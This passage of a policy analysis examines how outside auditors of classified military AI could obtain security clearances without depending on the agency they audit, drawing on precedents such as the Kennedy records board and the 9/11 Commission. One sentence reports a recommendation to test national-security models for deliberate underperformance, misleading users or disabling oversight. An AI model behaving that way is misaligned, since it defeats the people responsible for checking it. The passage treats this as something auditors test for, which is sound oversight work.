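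A sponsor that only requested clearances and paid for audits would not regulate any private party, so its supporters could try to distinguish it from the commission. That argument might not succeed, because the Court's earlier exception for expert boards without substantial executive power came from the 1935 decision it has now overruled. If the sponsor could also grant clearances or order an agency to open its files, it would be using a power that the Egan ruling places with the President, and its protection against removal would almost certainly fail.

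The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote. These rules restrain a regulator better than they would protect a sponsor, because a President may need a regulator to act, and so has a reason to keep enough members in place even if he or she dislikes its independence. A President who dislikes audits could dismiss the sponsor's members and leave their seats empty. Without a quorum, the sponsor could not make new agreements, and its auditors would lose their facility clearances as existing agreements ended. Congress could reduce this risk by letting career staff continue existing sponsorships during vacancies.

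Congress could also avoid the removal problem by placing the sponsor in the legislative branch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the Slaughter case that Congress may create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Helping Congress oversee military AI seems to fit that description. But under the industrial security rules, an executive agency is expected to sponsor a contractor's facility clearance, so Congress would have to change those rules or direct an executive agency to act on the legislative sponsor's requests.

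A sponsor whose board members the President can dismiss would still give an auditor some protection, unless the President himself opposed the audit. A programme manager who did not want the fog images tested could not dismiss anyone on the board, and would have to persuade the White House to do it.

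## When have outsiders been cleared without depending on the body they examine?

Congress has several times given outsiders access to classified files that agencies would have preferred to withhold. In the boldest case, five private citizens spent four years ordering the CIA, the FBI and other agencies to release records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. None of these arrangements was designed for testing software, and some covered only decades-old documents. But they are evidence of which approval steps Congress is willing to take away from an agency, and of how agencies use the steps they keep.

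### The Kennedy records board

Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived decades-old public suspicion about President Kennedy's assassination. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act*, which created the Assassination Records Review Board as an independent agency. The President nominated its five members after considering names suggested by the Society of American Archivists, the American Bar Association and two historians' associations, and the Senate confirmed them. Members could not be government employees or have worked on an earlier official inquiry into the killing.

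The act required officials to process nominees' clearances faster than usual but under the standard procedures. Nominees had to qualify for clearance before the Senate committee considered them, so security officials could still block someone they distrusted. Similar terms applied to the staff. The act names no sponsor, probably because the Board was a government agency and could request clearances for its own people.

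The Board also decided, in effect, what it needed to know. It could order any government office to hand over further records if it had "reason to believe" it required them. Because both members and staff had high-level clearances, "no agency could prevent a search through every file", according to the Assassination Records Review Board's *Executive Summary*. The staff used this power mostly at the CIA and FBI, but also sent requests to the NSA and the Defense Department. They read hundreds of documents for each relevant one. The Board ranked the records from these extra searches among the most important in the collection, and earlier investigators had never reviewed many of them. An AI auditor who sees only the logs an agency volunteers could similarly miss a lot.

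An agency that wanted to keep a record secret had to give the Assassination Records Review Board clear and convincing evidence of harm. If the Board ordered release anyway, only the President could overrule it, and he had to give written reasons. The Board's *Review Board Recommendations* explains that agencies therefore had to decide whether an appeal was worth the political capital. Agencies often objected to the Board's decisions but mostly complied.

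When the Assassination Records Review Board closed in September 1998, the National Archives held more than four million pages of records on the Kennedy assassination, with few redactions. The Board had voted on over 27,000 records that agencies had previously released only in part, and had persuaded agencies to release more than 33,000 others. These figures come from the Board itself. Most of the files were about 30 years old, so releasing them was less dangerous than publishing the error rates of a weapon now in service. But an AI auditor would mainly need the power to see such material, which is much smaller than the power to publish it.

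The Board also checked whether agencies had handed everything over. Each agency had to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, describing its searches and what it had found. If an agency had poor records systems or had not complied with the spirit of the act, staff questioned its officials under oath. This would be a useful model for AI audits. In the earlier drone example, an official who had to sign a similar statement listing every version of the target-recognition software in use would have a strong personal reason not to leave one out.

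The Board's worst problems were delays and staffing. The President was supposed to nominate members within 90 days, but Bush had signed the act just before an election and left the nominations to Bill Clinton. The members did not take office until April 1994, according to the Assassination Records Review Board's full final report. By then, agencies had begun sending records to the Archives without the Board's guidance, and they later had to redo much of that work.

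The ban on hiring current government staff kept out people with loyalties to the agencies, but it caused more delay because most recruits needed new security checks, which were slow and expensive. The fixed closing date also caused trouble, because staff left early to find other jobs and an uncooperative agency could wait for the Board to close. Congress extended the Board's term twice.

A new board might not be as independent. The President could remove the Board's members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and a removed member could go to court. The Justice Department had constitutional doubts about the Board's status even in 1992, and after the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, Congress probably could not give the same protection to members of a board that gives orders to agencies.

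### The State Department's historians

The State Department publishes *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series of diplomatic documents that began in 1861. A committee of scholars has advised on it since the 1950s. In the 1980s the committee asked to see the documents that officials had cut, to judge whether the published volumes were honest. It had reason to worry because the department's historians had no access to intelligence records, and a 1983 volume on Latin America therefore left out a CIA covert operation in Guatemala.

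Declassification officials resisted and considered the committee's support for openness a conflict of interest. In 1988 a senior official threatened to revoke its charter if it became "a burden for the Department", according to the Office of the Historian's *A Burden for the Department*. The department agreed to give the committee limited access to withheld documents but then abandoned the agreement, and the chairman, Warren Cohen, resigned in protest in February 1990. Readers were already calling a 1989 volume on Iran a "fraud" because it was so incomplete, according to the office's *A Civil War in the Department*. Senators and *The New York Times* took up the complaint.

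The department then tried to settle the matter without a law. By July 1990 officials accepted that the committee should be able to check volumes against withheld documents. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Unofficial Meeting Between HAC Members and Department Officials, July 1990*, they discussed Top Secret clearances with members, who would have to decide whether they wanted the responsibilities. In February 1991 the department proposed modest reforms that would have left the committee dependent on a departmental mandate. Congress gave the committee a statutory mandate in October 1991.

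Under this part of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State appoints all nine members of the Historical Advisory Committee, but must choose one from each of six lists drawn up by scholarly associations of historians, political scientists, archivists and international lawyers. No government employee can serve. Members "shall be granted the necessary security clearances", again subject to standard procedures, and a member who asks for a classified record "shall be deemed to have a need to know". The U.S. Code's *Procedures for identifying records for FRUS series* also requires agencies involved in foreign policy to develop procedures that give members full access to the original, unrevised records.

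The need-to-know clause is probably the best existing model for a law on AI auditors. Security officials can still reject a member they consider untrustworthy, but nobody can deny a cleared member a document by saying that the work does not require it. A similar clause could have settled the argument over live mission logs in the drone example, if Congress had defined "records" broadly enough to include data and software.

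When Bush signed the 1991 law, he said officials must interpret it in line with his constitutional authority to prevent the disclosure of state secrets, which would have given a later President grounds to withhold a particular document. Still, the law seems to have ended the quarrel inside the State Department. According to the Office of the Historian's *Implementing the FRUS Statute, 1992–2002*, the department never again challenged the committee's authority to advise on the standard Congress had set. But declassification remained slow, and the department kept missing the 30-year legal deadline for publication.

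James Goldgeier, a former committee member, described the process in an interview, *Trump fires historians who put together unbiased accounts of U.S. foreign policy* (Central Florida Public Media, 2025). Government historians collect records from the White House, the State and Defense Departments and the CIA, then submit their draft volumes to those agencies for declassification. The committee helps clear bottlenecks and advises whether a volume is still accurate without a document that an agency refuses to release. Members can see the evidence, but the agencies decide what to release. The committee's main recourse is its yearly report to Congress and the Secretary.

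The State Department also kept control of appointments. Under the Office of the Historian's *Charter of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation*, the department's Historian coordinates members' clearances and access. The American Historical Association reported that the department used to routinely approve the committee's requests to renew members, but had stopped doing so by 2018.

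In late April 2025 President Trump dismissed all nine members of the committee, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The American Historical Association protested that federal law requires a permanent committee, which could not do its work without members. The State Department cancelled the committee's September and December meetings, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). The 1991 law does not restrict dismissals or set a deadline for filling vacancies. With no members left to request documents, officials did not have to dispute anyone's clearance or need-to-know.

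### The 9/11 Commission

The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had stronger political support than any AI auditor is likely to have. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* placed it in the legislative branch. The President chose the chairman, and congressional leaders of both parties chose the other nine members. Agencies had to cooperate in "expeditiously providing" clearances to members and staff, but only "to the extent possible pursuant to existing procedures and requirements". The law set no deadline for these clearances, even though the commission had to report within 18 months.

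In early March 2003, more than three months into those 18, only three of the ten commissioners had clearances, according to OODA Loop (2003). The law required the commission to begin with the work of an earlier congressional inquiry, but Slade Gorton, a commissioner and former Republican senator, could not read the inquiry's classified findings. "The slowdown is our own clearances," he said, in a news story reposted in Eschaton's *9/11 Investigators Unable to Get Security Clearances To Do Jobs* (2003). The FBI was still doing background checks.

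The 9/11 Commission's staff waited longer for clearances than its commissioners did. Undated meeting notes by the Family Steering Committee, which represented relatives of the victims, record that all the commissioners had clearances but only half the staff did, and that the rest expected to wait about another month. By July 8 the staff of more than 60 had the clearances they needed, according to the commission's *First Interim Report* (2003). The commission credited the administration with speeding up the process, but by then over seven of the commission's 18 months had passed.

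The clearances did not guarantee the commission access to what it needed. By July it had sent 44 sets of document requests to 16 agencies, and most of the documents it needed had still not arrived. The Defense Department had not answered requests about NORAD, the command responsible for defending North American airspace. The White House had not refused any request outright, but it had sometimes imposed conditions on how the commission used its documents. The administration also generally insisted that agency representatives attend interviews with serving officials, and the commission objected. In an audit, engineers might be less willing to disclose a fault in their software if someone from head office were present.

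By September the 9/11 Commission had access to more than two million pages, according to its *Second Interim Report* (2003). It did not get access to the President's daily intelligence briefs until November, when the two sides reached a special agreement (Kean and Hamilton, *9/11 Panel*, 2003). The commission had to negotiate even though it could issue subpoenas and had constant press attention. One reason may be the wording of its access clause, which required agencies to supply information "to the extent authorized by law". That left more room for dispute than the Kennedy board's power to direct agencies to produce records.

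Congress has used nearly the same clearance clause for commissions that would investigate human space flight accidents. That clause is now in the U.S. Code under *Security clearances for Commission members and staff*. Congress could easily copy it again for AI auditors. The commission's experience suggests adding a deadline and, more importantly, a stronger right to information.

### Clearances through another agency or institution

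The Department of Homeland Security already arranges clearances for people who will see other agencies' secrets, under two executive orders issued by Barack Obama. Order 13549 of 2010 put the department in charge of a programme for state, local, tribal and private-sector staff, who normally receive clearances only up to Secret. Order 13691 of 2015 is the basis for a programme that shares classified warnings about cyberattacks with companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants.

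The infrastructure programme requires no contract to supply goods or services. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a company executive signs a security agreement with Homeland Security, and the company names a cleared employee to track who is eligible. The Defense Department handles industrial security for Homeland Security's other contractors but not for this programme. An engineer at a power company can therefore read a warning based on, say, NSA's intelligence without asking NSA to sponsor a clearance.

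One agency can therefore routinely sponsor people who need another agency's information. In this case, however, everyone involved wants the engineer to have the warning. The programme covers only companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, so a university laboratory that wanted to test military software would not qualify. Homeland Security also cannot share secrets that other agencies control. For example, the regulations leave sensitive compartmented information under the control of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and nuclear secrets under that of the Energy Department.

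A scholar can also get a clearance through an institution that already has a facility clearance. The National Academies, a private nonprofit that advises the government on science, appoint committees of volunteer experts, some of which do classified studies. The expert's university does not need a facility clearance, its president does not have to fill in a security questionnaire, and the Academies' security office handles the paperwork. The Academies also choose the committee's members, much as JASON chooses its own.

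The agency that pays for the study still has most of the control. According to the National Academies' *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions*, committee members' clearances last only while they work on an active contract that requires classified access, and the sponsoring agency can suspend or revoke those clearances. Members need the sponsor's approval to attend a meeting about compartmented intelligence at another site. They normally cannot take even unclassified notes out of a classified session, partly because a member who marks them wrongly could lose a clearance. The Academies have made exceptions in a few cases where the sponsor explicitly agreed.

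If the Army commissioned an Academies study of its own targeting software, it could not pick the testers, which would be an improvement on hiring them directly. But it would agree on the questions in advance and could decline to pay for a second study. Congress sometimes orders such studies by law, which makes them harder for an agency to avoid, though it usually tells that same agency to sign the contract. The study would be more independent if another body paid for it and the law required the Army to provide the data.

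### Access without a contract

Some routes to classified information require no contract. Section 4.4 of Obama's 2009 classification order, Executive Order 13526, allows agencies to waive need-to-know for people engaged in historical research, and for former presidents, vice presidents and senior presidential appointees. The historian must still be eligible for access. A senior official of the originating agency must also determine in writing that access is consistent with national security, and must take steps to protect the material.

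Earlier presidents' orders contained similar provisions, so it is not a new idea that an outsider can have a good reason to read secrets without doing government work. An evaluator might even argue that studying a retired targeting system through its old logs is historical research. But the agency can refuse the waiver, so it doesn't help an auditor whose findings officials fear, even if it helps a historian they are inclined to trust.

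The Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrets are more unusual, because they let the person who wants access apply directly. The law treats certain information about nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and atomic energy as "Restricted Data", whoever produced it. Under Part 725 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants can ask the department for a permit to access Restricted Data relevant to civil uses of atomic energy. They must show a potential use for the information in a business, trade or profession. Anyone who will see it still needs security approval.

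The government introduced access permits in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build a nuclear industry and they could not plan reactors without seeing its research. It accepted commercial usefulness as a reason for access, so companies did not first have to win a classified contract. A permit system for AI auditors could similarly accept professional evaluation as a reason. The existing nuclear permits would not help these auditors much, because they cover only civil applications, and the Energy Department both owns most of the secrets and decides who gets a permit. It is unclear how often anyone now uses the permits or the historians' waiver.

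### Advisers to the surveillance court

In another arrangement, judges choose the outsiders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves government surveillance for foreign intelligence, and for most of its history it heard only from the government's lawyers. In 2015 Congress told the presiding judges of the court and its appeals court to designate at least five people who could serve as independent advisers (50 U.S.C. § 1803(i)). The court generally appoints one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, and it can also appoint technical experts.

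The court decides which applications, precedents and other materials are relevant to an adviser's work. The executive branch determines whether the adviser is eligible for access to classified information, and an eligible adviser can see such information only as far as national security allows. The law does not require the government to hand over privileged material. An intelligence agency therefore has some grounds for withholding material, but it must make its case to a judge who is considering its request for surveillance powers, so it has a reason to cooperate.

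Some of these advisers could understand an AI system well enough to question it. For instance, if an agency used a model to select whose messages to search, an adviser might persuade the judges to ask about the model's error rate. But the advisers answer questions that arise in the court's cases and cannot open an inquiry on their own, and most military AI would never come before this court. Like the lawyers for Guantánamo detainees, they depend on a judge with a case to decide.

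### Canada's review agency

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which Parliament established in 2019, is a permanent reviewer with a general right to see classified information. It reviews the intelligence services and the national security activities of any other federal department. The government appoints its members on the Prime Minister's recommendation, after consulting party leaders in Parliament. The agency chooses most of its own reviews and hires its own staff, who need security clearances like other officials in sensitive posts.

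The agency's founding act entitles it to timely access to any information a department holds that is relevant to a review, including legally privileged advice. The main exception is Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. A department therefore has no general power to decide that a reviewer does not need to know something. The agency can make findings and recommendations but cannot order a department to change its practices. It consults departments before publishing so that its reports do not reveal secrets.

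The agency could in principle ask for a classified model, its test data and its logs under the same power it uses for documents, though it has complained in its annual reports about delays in getting access. An American version would also face a legal problem that Canada's does not. The Canadian Parliament can limit the government's control of secrets by statute, whereas an American President can claim that part of this control comes directly from the Constitution.

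### Which approval steps moved

The outsiders with the strongest rights of access worked for public bodies. The Kennedy board was an executive agency, the 9/11 Commission belonged to the legislative branch, and Canada's reviewers work for a permanent state institution. None of them needed a sponsor for a private organisation's facility clearance. A university laboratory or nonprofit would still need one unless Congress changed the requirement or a public body took on the testers as temporary staff.

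It is unclear whether even the stronger laws cover special access programmes. The Historical Advisory Committee's law overrides need-to-know for "any law or regulation governing access to classified records". That looks broad enough to cover such programmes, but the law does not mention them. Congress would do better to name them in a law for AI auditors, because the agency could otherwise argue that a programme's access list is a separate requirement.

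The table covers the other five approval steps. "Yes" means the arrangement moved the step away from the body under examination or, where there was no examination, from the agency that owns the information. In every case, security officials still decided whom to trust.

| Arrangement | Sponsorship or selection | Scope | Need-to-know | Renewal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy records board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Congress set its term | Yes, unless the President objected |
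| Historical Advisory Committee | Partly, associations nominate six of nine | Yes, set by law | Yes | No | No |
| 9/11 Commission | Yes | Yes | Partly, after negotiation | Yes, Congress set its term | Partly, secrecy rules still applied |
| Homeland Security's infrastructure programme | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| National Academies committees | Partly, the Academies choose members | No | No | No | No |
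| Historians' waiver | No | No | No, the agency may waive it | No | No |
| Restricted Data permits | Partly, applicants apply themselves | Partly | Partly, a professional use is enough | No | No |
| Surveillance court advisers | Yes | Yes, the court decides | Partly | Yes | No |
| Canada's review agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, except Cabinet confidences | Yes | Partly, after consulting departments |

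## How would independent sponsorship for AI auditors work?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an independent body to sponsor the clearances of outsiders who audit the government's own classified AI. Several proposals contain parts of such a plan. Some would have cleared people examine AI companies' models, and others would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, but few cover the systems that military services or intelligence agencies run. The four designs compared below combine these parts with older laws, and no organisation seems to have proposed any of them in full.

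### What people have proposed

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing clearance sponsorship. The paper compares nine audit systems in fields such as aviation, accounting and cybersecurity for nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, the possible harm to others was severe and a company's claims were expensive to check. The paper recommends that public bodies, or specialists they appoint, carry out the deepest tests of advanced models, in which testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It also suggests requiring security clearances for these tests.

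Stein and colleagues assume civilian settings and private developers, and don't say who would sponsor the clearances. But a classified targeting system would score high on all their criteria, so their reasoning seems to count against letting the service that runs it choose the tester.

One proposal does cover military AI, but through contracts instead of law. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee, would have an AI company review its government contracts through a seven-member body. Two or three members would hold Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence. For targeting systems, a "mutually agreed neutral auditor" would check that the customer was following the terms. If the customer obstructed the company's monitoring or audit rights, the company would suspend its AI within 15 days.

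The neutral auditor would still need a sponsor, and the Pentagon could reject any candidate it disliked. It would probably also reject the suspension clause, because the June 2026 White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI the military depends on. The company could then turn down the contract, but a competitor might take it.

Other proposals deal with who chooses the auditor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to AI companies and pay them from industry fees. Their proposal resembles the Gujarat reform, which also combined assigned auditors with a central fund, except that their fee scheme would be optional for companies. Their four recommendations concern companies' models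 and do not address clearances.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan House discussion draft, would let companies choose their auditors but give those auditors stronger rights. Twice a year, large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department's AI centre. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any material limit on what it could see.

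The draft's licensing and access rules do not mention clearances, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A verifier would have to consider whether a model might help a terrorist build a weapon, but not what could happen when the military lawfully uses the same model to pick targets.

The proposals that do concern military AI mostly rely on the Pentagon to examine itself or its suppliers. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends checking whether a model deliberately underperforms, misleads its users or tries to disable its oversight. Apollo tests models for such behaviour itself, but it proposes running these checks through the departments' own testing programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill under which companies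 with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would report break-ins, model weaknesses and worrying behaviour to the Pentagon. Nobody outside the Pentagon would learn from these reports how it uses the AI it buys.

Few outside AI experts already hold clearances. To address this, *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI, proposes a national reserve of vetted specialists whom the government could call up as temporary employees in an AI-related emergency. Possible hosts include the White House, NIST, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments. The reserve could also supply auditors between emergencies, provided that someone other than the audited agency chose them.

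### Why the Pentagon's research centres are a poor fit

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are outside the civil service but already have cleared staff and secure buildings. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some of them to assess AI models as a check on NSA's work, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NSA both sets and applies the classified benchmark for models' hacking ability, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. FFRDCs do not depend on AI developers for money because their agreements restrict their outside work.

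That is a good reason to trust an FFRDC's judgment of a company's model, but it is weak evidence that the centre is independent of NSA. The four centres Liu names all work for the Defense Department, and NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

The difficulty is greater if the audit covers the Pentagon's own AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) counted 42 centres with 12 sponsoring agencies, including 16 under the Energy Department and 10 under the Pentagon. Federal purchasing rules let an agency create a centre only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Contracts last up to five years, and the agency can renew them after a review. A centre may see sensitive government files and company secrets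 that an ordinary contractor would not, but it may not use this access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

The rules also require a centre to be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to its sponsor. Full disclosure makes sense when the sponsor wants candid advice about someone else's product. But if a Pentagon centre planned to test one of the Pentagon's own targeting systems in fog, it would have to tell the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also approve everything its centres do before the work goes on contract. It can withdraw that approval abruptly, as it did in 2025 when it cancelled the Institute for Defense Analyses' testing tasks.

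University-affiliated research centres, a similar kind of organisation, have more freedom to compete for other work, but in 2021 the Pentagon or one of its services sponsored all 13 of them.

A centre with a civilian sponsor would be more independent of the agency it audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a centre under the Commerce Department to study and evaluate AI models. The centre's main aims would be commercial, such as setting standards and promoting exports. The memo says staff "may need security clearances", for instance to find out whether a model could leak particular secrets, but it does not propose audits of military systems. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. Commerce would also have to show that no existing organisation could do the job, and the Pentagon might reply that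 its own centres already can.

Even a civilian centre might have a parent organisation that depends on the Pentagon. MITRE, for example, runs Commerce's existing FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity, and also runs one of the Pentagon's. Its managers might hesitate to let the Commerce centre embarrass the Pentagon, their larger customer.

The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors set a laboratory's objectives and let it choose the methods. That is probably good advice for research, but an audit can go wrong when the sponsor sets the objective. If the objective is to measure accuracy on stored clear-weather images, being free to choose its methods will not help the centre find out what happens in fog.

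### Four possible sponsors

Current rules require a sponsor to have a legitimate need for access. Congress could create that need by making audits of national security AI part of the sponsor's legal duties. The President could do the same by executive order, though a later President could revoke it. The table assumes that Congress or the President has made this change and, except where noted, no others.

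| | Civilian agency | FFRDC or National Academies | GAO | Board created by statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditors | The agency | The centre or the Academies, for work their sponsor approves | GAO | The board |
| Who pays | Congress, through the agency's budget | The agency that commissions the audit | Congress | Congress |
| Who decides need-to-know | The audited agency | The audited agency | The audited agency, subject to GAO's legal right to records | The audited agency, unless the statute limits its discretion |
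| Who can dismiss or stop the sponsor | The President or the department head | The commissioning agency, by ending the work | Congress can remove GAO's head, but the President cannot | The President can dismiss the members, after the Slaughter ruling |
| What happens if the audited agency refuses | The sponsor can ask the White House to intervene | The centre can ask its own sponsor for help | GAO can tell Congress and, in most cases, sue | The board follows whatever procedure the statute provides |

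Among civilian agencies, the Energy Department is probably the best candidate. It runs its own industrial security programme, so DCSA would not have to handle the auditor's facility clearance. An auditor sponsored by Commerce would still go through DCSA, because the Defense Department handles industrial security for Commerce's contractors. The Energy Department's laboratories also have plenty of computers and AI researchers. But the department builds nuclear weapons for the military and may not want to antagonise it. The head of any civilian agency also serves the same President as the Secretary of Defense, and the White House could halt the agency's publications as it did the Commerce centre's.

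The National Academies can more credibly claim to choose testers independently than a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can, but both can do only the work that an agency will pay for. Congress could fund the audit through an agency other than the one being audited. For example, it could give the Energy Department money to commission an Academies audit of an Army system, though the Army could still withhold the data.

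GAO has the strongest protection from the President, and no agency can cancel its work. It could hire testers itself or contract with a laboratory. The Pentagon has long handled industrial security for GAO's contractors by agreement, so GAO may be able to sponsor a laboratory's facility clearance without the rule change that another legislative body would probably need. Its main weakness is in auditing intelligence work, where the President can block it from suing for records. GAO also bases much of its work on what congressional committees want, and a committee that supports a weapon may not ask for an audit of it.

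Congress could give a new board any powers the Constitution allows. A Biden-era commentary that Brewminate reposted suggests modelling oversight of national security AI on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board's work shows the promise of this design, as its staff read highly classified files about NSA surveillance and published long reports on them. Its weakness became clear in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

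Any sponsor would have to keep auditors cleared between audits. LawAI suggests retainers and umbrella contracts with several organisations, under which the government can order work quickly. An umbrella contract for AI audits could give each laboratory a continuing reason to hold a facility clearance, if the contract led to regular work. The sponsor should hold the contract itself to avoid the trouble that JASON's customers had in 2019.

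The sponsor could also hire testers as special government employees, who work no more than 130 days a year. Their laboratory would then not need a facility clearance, which would suit many universities. But federal conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the testers personally, so someone with stock options in an AI company might have to sell them to do a few weeks' work.

Auditors would also need somewhere to work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes a pilot in which small businesses and universities could use secure offices run by private companies. Auditors could discuss early results there, away from the audited service's staff. But the proposal would put a Pentagon official in charge of the pilot, so an independent sponsor would do better to rent its own space.

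### The nonprofit's audit under two designs

Suppose the 15-person nonprofit from the earlier example wants to test the military service's target-recognition system. In the first design, Congress makes the Energy Department an independent sponsor but changes nothing else.

The Energy Department writes the agreement, pays for the test and requests the clearances, so the nonprofit no longer has to persuade the service's contracting office to sponsor it. The department's security staff examine the nonprofit's managers and its London donor, and the two foreign engineers are still unlikely to take part. The nonprofit receives its facility clearance, which no longer depends on whether the service wants to renew.

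The testers then ask the service for the software, its test images and its logs from live missions. The service supplies the software and the images but says the testers do not need the logs. The Energy Department cannot overrule the service, because the information belongs to the service. The testers measure 96% accuracy on the images, most of which show clear weather.

Suppose that 30% of the vehicles in the field appear in fog, and the software identifies only 60% of those and 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy in the field is then about 85% (0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 60%). The testers cannot calculate this without the logs, so they report the same figure as a team picked by the service would, even though they are cleared and the service did not choose them.

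In the second design, a statute creates a board and establishes that the auditors the board assigns need the records, data and software of the system under audit. The board draws the nonprofit by lot from a list of qualified groups and clears it in the usual way. The service must give the board a signed list of every version of the system in use and every store of mission data.

When the service objects to releasing logs, it has to say which ones and why. Suppose it shows that 40 of 2,000 logs would reveal where a special forces team was hiding. The board agrees to leave those out, and the testers work from the other 1,960. They find the problem with fog and report an accuracy of about 85%, with a breakdown by weather. The service may be able to keep the breakdown classified, but the board and the relevant congressional committees can read it.

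Almost all of the improvement between the two designs comes from the change in need-to-know. Independent sponsorship lets the nonprofit begin the audit and makes it less afraid of losing its clearance, which may encourage it to ask harder questions. But if the service can decline to answer them, the main effect of independent sponsorship is that the service refuses midway through the audit instead of at the start.

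### Remedies for a refusal

The most powerful remedy would be a legal presumption that a cleared auditor on an assigned audit has a need-to-know for the system's software, test data, logs and earlier results. The agency could rebut the presumption for a particular item by showing that sharing it would be unusually dangerous. The law for the State Department's historical committee already goes further by treating members as needing any record they request.

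For AI, the presumption should bind agencies that supply data and any special access programmes, as well as the agency under audit. A targeting system, for example, may use images from the National Reconnaissance Office. The presumption should also bar the audited agency from deleting logs once it learns that an audit is coming, because a right to see records does not prevent their deletion.

Requiring agencies to give written reasons by a deadline would deal with those that don't answer. GAO's access statute is a useful starting point. If an agency does not produce a record, GAO can send the agency's head a written request, and the head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why. GAO can then report the matter to Congress and the President, and may sue after another 20 days.

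Forty days would be slow for AI, though. A service that retrains its model every three months could use up nearly half the life of a version without missing a deadline. Ten working days might be enough for logs that already exist, with silence counting as a refusal that the auditor can appeal. Officials could still give the same vague reason every time, but the sponsor would have a record of who refused what.

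Allowing appeals outside the agency would make it riskier for the agency to give a vague reason. The main difficulty is finding someone to hear those appeals. Under the Kennedy records law, agencies could appeal only to the President, which discouraged weak objections. A President might accept that role for a handful of old documents but would probably hand disputes over mission logs to national security aides, who tend to work closely with the agencies. The Defense Department sits on the existing interagency classification panel, so that panel would not be fully independent either.

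A three-person panel might work better, with one member each from the sponsor, the agency and the National Archives office that oversees classification. The panel would decide only whether the audit needs an item and whether a substitute would do, such as having the service run the testers' code on the logs and return the scores. Security officials would still decide whom to trust, which should reduce any conflict with the Egan ruling, though a President could still object to being bound by the panel's decision.

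Notice to Congress would be the easiest remedy to adopt, and the Defense Department already has a similar rule. To protect national security, the Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general, but the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days and the Secretary must send Congress the reasons. The same rule for outside auditors would force a senior official to sign any refusal. Its effect would depend on whether anyone in Congress cared about the AI system, and a committee that received dozens of notices might stop reading them.

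A sponsor could make refusals more visible by publishing how many requests each agency had refused, which should rarely reveal a secret. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would similarly have the company tell its AI staff each year how often its leaders had overridden the review body. Auditors could also be required to state what they were unable to see, as Obernolte and Trahan would require of verifiers. A reader who learned that the testers had no mission logs would then know not to rely too heavily on the 96% figure.

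The law would have to let the sponsor publish that statement unless officials showed it was itself classified. Otherwise the agency could approve the accuracy figure and cut the sentence explaining its limits.

Congress could adopt deadlines, notices and published counts with little constitutional dispute. These would help with slow or careless offices but do little about a service willing to take some criticism to keep its logs private. Against such a service, the sponsor would need the presumption, an appeal, and the President's cooperation or at least his indifference.

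### Could the existing overseers do it?

An opponent of independent sponsorship could reasonably ask why Congress should create a new right of access before it has made full use of the existing ones. Inspectors general, GAO and congressional committees already have clearances and legal powers, and they have handled secrets for decades. Adding outside auditors would mean more people to vet and more copies of sensitive data.

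In the 2020 article "Secrecy Surrogates", Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has advised the National Security Council, argued that the usual overseers, such as congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers, provide only a limited check on what the executive branch does in secret. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, applies this concern to AI. The first box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow, and the second is the secrecy around national security work. A committee member with access to the secret work may still be unable to judge whether the system works, and experts who could judge it don't have that access.

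Deeks's remedy is to look for others who can pressure the government. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a short article that shares the book's title, points out that technology companies have expertise and infrastructure the government needs. Foreign allies may also see some of the American military's tools, and can make their cooperation depend on how the military uses them. The public cannot see those tools, but can influence them by expressing views on similar unclassified AI.

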